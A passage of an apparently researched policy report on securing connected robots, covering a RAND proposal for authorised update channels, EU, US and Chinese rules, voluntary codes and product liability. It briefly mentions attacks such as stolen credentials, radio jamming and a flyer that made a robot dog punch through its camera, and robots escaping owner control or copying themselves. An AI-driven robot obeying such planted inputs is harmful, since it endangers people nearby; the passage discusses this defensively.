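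RAND doesn't estimate the cost, which would depend largely on how the software gets to the station. If the station downloads it, attackers could target the station and the server behind it instead. If technicians bring it, monthly updates for robots in 1,000 homes would cost $1.2 million a year, assuming $100 a visit. The technicians' USB sticks could also bring in malware, as apparently happened with Stuxnet.

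Owners would also lose some functions. They couldn't start a vacuum cleaner from the office, and a robot whose language model runs on a remote server couldn't plan its chores. The maker could put the model on the robot instead, but powerful onboard computing is one of the features that worry RAND most.

Somebody would also have to decide who counts as authorised. If every robot accepted the same key, one theft would expose them all, as with Yarbo's shared password. Giving each robot its own key would avoid this, but a police officer facing a runaway robot would then have to find the right one.

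Several kinds of trouble would still get through:

- **Stolen credentials.** The certificates that could be used to command other people's Shark vacuums were genuine, so encryption would not have kept an intruder out.
- **Flaws in the receiver.** A robot has to process a message before it can reject it, and a programming error at that stage may let in somebody who has no key.
- **Jamming.** Radio noise can block the channel without breaking the encryption. If the robot carries on without a link, it loses its remote stop. If it halts, the jammer can halt every robot within range.
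- **Words and pictures.** The flyer that made a robot dog punch reached it through the camera.
- **The maker's mistakes.** A bad update would reach the whole fleet at its next charge, unless the maker released it in stages.

Some of RAND's other proposals undermine the single channel because they would require additional receivers, for keep-away signals and for instructions on where to shut down. A keep-away signal at a refinery has to reach every make of robot, so it can't use a channel private to one operator. RAND offers these policies as examples and acknowledges that they would involve trade-offs, so it may not have meant them all to be adopted together.

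The plan seems best suited to warehouses and hospitals, which have staff, fixed charging points and one operator responsible for the whole fleet. It is a poor fit for driverless taxis, which benefit from live information about road closures and power cuts.

### What the law requires

This is the position in December 2026:

| Rule | Feature it limits | Whom it binds | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
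| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Connections to networks and devices | Mainly makers of connected products sold in the EU | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Connections, and the tasks and movements of machines that change their own behaviour | Mainly makers of machinery sold in the EU | From 20 January 2027 |
| ISO 10218:2025, security clauses | Connections that could make an industrial robot unsafe | Companies that adopt the standard or whose customers demand it | Since 2025 |
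| US FCC listing | Mobility combined with a connection, in foreign-made robots | Companies bringing new models to the American market | Since 28 July 2026 |
| US bills on Chinese robots | Sale or use of the whole robot | The armed forces, infrastructure operators or sellers, depending on the bill | Only if they become law |
| China's nine planned humanoid standards | Mechanical safety, among other things | Makers of humanoids | Not yet, as consultation opened on 2 December 2026 |

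The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products whose foreseeable use involves a direct or indirect data connection (Budapest Business Journal, *Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026), so it would cover a window-cleaning robot that goes online only through its owner's phone. The Act's reporting duties have begun (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026). Makers must report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, and the first warning can be due within 24 hours (Mercer, *EU cyber-reporting rules start September 11*, 2026). The Shark flaw exposed hundreds of thousands of vacuums, but it probably wouldn't have triggered this duty because there is no evidence that criminals used it.

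From December 2027, makers must also provide security updates and limit the points where an outsider could get in. The second duty is the legal requirement closest to Borenstein and Miller's question, though a maker can presumably meet it by securing a connection instead of leaving it out.

### Tampering and self-changing machines

The Machinery Regulation makes security part of machine safety. Nemko's *EU Machinery Regulation*, a guide from a testing company, explains that connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazardous situation, and that makers must secure control software against tampering. Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta* adds that a machine must identify the software it needs to run safely and collect evidence of every change to it, including authorised ones. This evidence should help investigators tell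 a hijacking from a maker's mistake, though it won't prevent hijackings.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) requires machines whose behaviour evolves to have control systems that keep them within their defined task and movement space. This meaningfully restricts a warehouse vehicle but restricts a household humanoid much less, because the humanoid's maker could define the task as housework and the space as the whole home.

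The regulation also requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning to perform safety functions, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. That requirement doesn't clearly cover a robot with a conventional emergency stop and a language model that only plans its chores. An amendment published in July 2026 changes both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will now appear only in the Machinery Regulation, and the European Commission still has to set them, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German workplace-safety body.

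In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), machine makers asked to delay the security rules until December 2027, to coincide with the Cyber Resilience Act. They said the technical standards weren't ready and companies might have to go through compliance twice. IBF Solutions reports that the missing standards include one on protection against tampering. The European Trade Union Confederation opposed any delay, arguing in CEN-CENELEC's *‘Don’t Stop Me Now’* that connected machines already expose workers to cyberattacks and remote interference.

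The EU Machinery Regulation will still apply from its original date, according to *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business*, from the Swedish research institute RISE. Where a standard isn't finished, manufacturers will have to judge for themselves how much protection is enough. But postponing the date would have allowed nearly eleven more months of sales under the old rules, and factory machines often run for decades.

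The regulation excludes household appliances that EU electrical or radio law already covers, which probably means most robot vacuums. Connected vacuums must still meet security requirements for radio equipment, which have applied since August 2025.

### American and Chinese rules

The FCC's listing is based on where a robot comes from, regardless of how secure it is, so it would not keep out an American-made robot that has no login. The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) quotes a government finding that hostile actors could use foreign robots to spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots". According to Sidley, to count as American, a robot must be manufactured in the United States, and domestic parts must make up more than 65% of the cost of its components, rising to 75% in 2029.

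China has roughly 85% of the humanoid market, according to CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products*, so the listing affects most of the leading makers. They have until 1 January 2028 to apply for the Department of War's approval. The listing exempts regulated medical devices, which might include some robots strong enough to lift a patient.

The House of Representatives passed a bill in July that would narrow the listing's exemption for federal agencies by barring the armed forces from using Chinese robots (Chen, 2026, *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*). Lawmakers have also proposed keeping Chinese humanoids and four-legged robots out of critical infrastructure (IANS, 2026, *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security*), and a bill from June could ban Chinese-made robots from the American market (IANS, 2026,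 *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security fears*).

China already has a reporting rule that appears to cover connected robots. Since September 2021, makers of network products have had to tell the industry ministry about a security flaw within two days of learning of it, even if nobody has exploited it. The rule is broader than the European duty and would presumably have applied to a flaw like Shark's. The Chinese state may therefore learn of flaws in robots working abroad before their makers have fixed them.

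### Voluntary codes

In 2010 a British working group wrote five Principles of Robotics for designers and users. Under the third, robots are products that designers should make safe and secure. *The scourge of the RoboTroll is already upon us* (Winfield, 2013) quotes the group's commentary, which calls for processes to show that robots are "secure as far as possible" from hackers.

Winfield, a member of the group, describes an intruder who took over a networked baby monitor with a motorised camera. The intruder read the child's name above her bed, shouted abuse at her, and turned the camera towards her parents when they came in. The monitor had password protection. Its maker could have agreed with the principle and still sold the same product, because the principle doesn't specify how much security is enough.

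The British Standards Institution's BS 8611, first published in 2016, is more practical. Designers who follow it treat ethical hazards much as they treat physical ones, by identifying them, assessing the risk and reducing it. The hazards it covers include loss of privacy, deception, and self-learning systems that exceed their remit. But it is guidance, not a specification, so a maker can't have a robot certified against it. Neither document sets a maximum force, range or running time. They are most likely to change a design when a buyer, such as a hospital, writes them into a contract.

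### Features that the rules leave out

The rules in force mostly cover network connections. ISO 10218 limits the contact forces of industrial robots, but not of humanoids that perform in public. China's planned standard on mechanical safety might help fill that gap.

None of the rules in the table limits how long a robot may run or requires a person to approve its next charge. The Machinery Regulation addresses self-maintenance only by requiring an autonomous machine to travel safely within its working area, including when it goes to recharge, as CEMA explains. This requirement prevents collisions but doesn't stop a hijacked robot from charging itself indefinitely.

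None of them mentions robots that build copies of themselves either, but the Machinery Regulation may cover such robots indirectly. It treats a person who builds a machine for their own use as its manufacturer, so the owner of a self-copying robot would presumably have to assess every copy before using it. A factory that followed the law couldn't let its machines multiply unchecked, but the duty wouldn't stop a robot that had escaped its owner's control.

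Vermeer and colleagues suggest a possible ban on fully automated operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials. This would restrict some robot factories because of what they produce, whether or not they can copy themselves. For software, the EU's AI Act does name self-copying as a risk for the makers of the most capable models to consider.

Self-copying robots still depend on ready-made modules, so the lack of specific rules does little harm today. RAND argues for acting early because designs and standards are easier to change before robots become widespread.

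### Liability for foreseen harm

Borenstein and Miller worried that a company that studies how its robot might hurt someone could face more liability if the harm then happens, because its own files would show that it knew of the risk. This happened to Ford, whose crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank was vulnerable in rear collisions. After a fatal fire, a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. But Ford had sold the car without fixing the problem, and a company that removes a hazard it finds is much less likely to be held liable because of its files.

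Even so, a robot maker can save money by not studying a hazard. Suppose a robot has a 5% chance of causing an accident with $10 million in damages. If the maker hasn't studied the hazard, victims can prove only half the time that it should have known, so its expected liability is $250,000. Studying and fixing the hazard costs $300,000, so the maker would spend $50,000 more by doing so, even if nobody could successfully sue it after the repair.

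Strict liability changes the result, because the maker pays for harm from a defect whether or not it was careless. A maker that doesn't study the hazard then faces $500,000 in expected damages. If the repair reduces the chance of an accident to 1%, studying and fixing the hazard is cheaper, at $300,000 plus $100,000 in expected damages, or $400,000 in total.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, largely takes this approach and includes software. A maker can usually escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. That defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, so a maker cannot qualify for it by choosing not to look for defects. The maker may also be liable if it fails to supply a security update that the product needs to stay safe.

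Borenstein and Miller suggested laws that reward companies for sincere efforts to anticipate problems. One such law could keep a company's hazard studies out of court. American federal courts already stop victims from using safety improvements made after an accident as proof of negligence, partly so that companies won't hesitate to make them. Extending this protection to studies done before an accident would encourage companies to look for hazards, but it would also hide the evidence against a company that found a danger and sold the product anyway. The protection could apply only if the company had fixed the hazard or reported it to a regulator.

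Such a rule would still depend on employees being willing to put warnings in writing. If engineers expect to lose their jobs over a warning, they may never record the hazard in the company's files. Robert Gruendel alleges that he lost his job at Figure AI over a warning, which the company denies.
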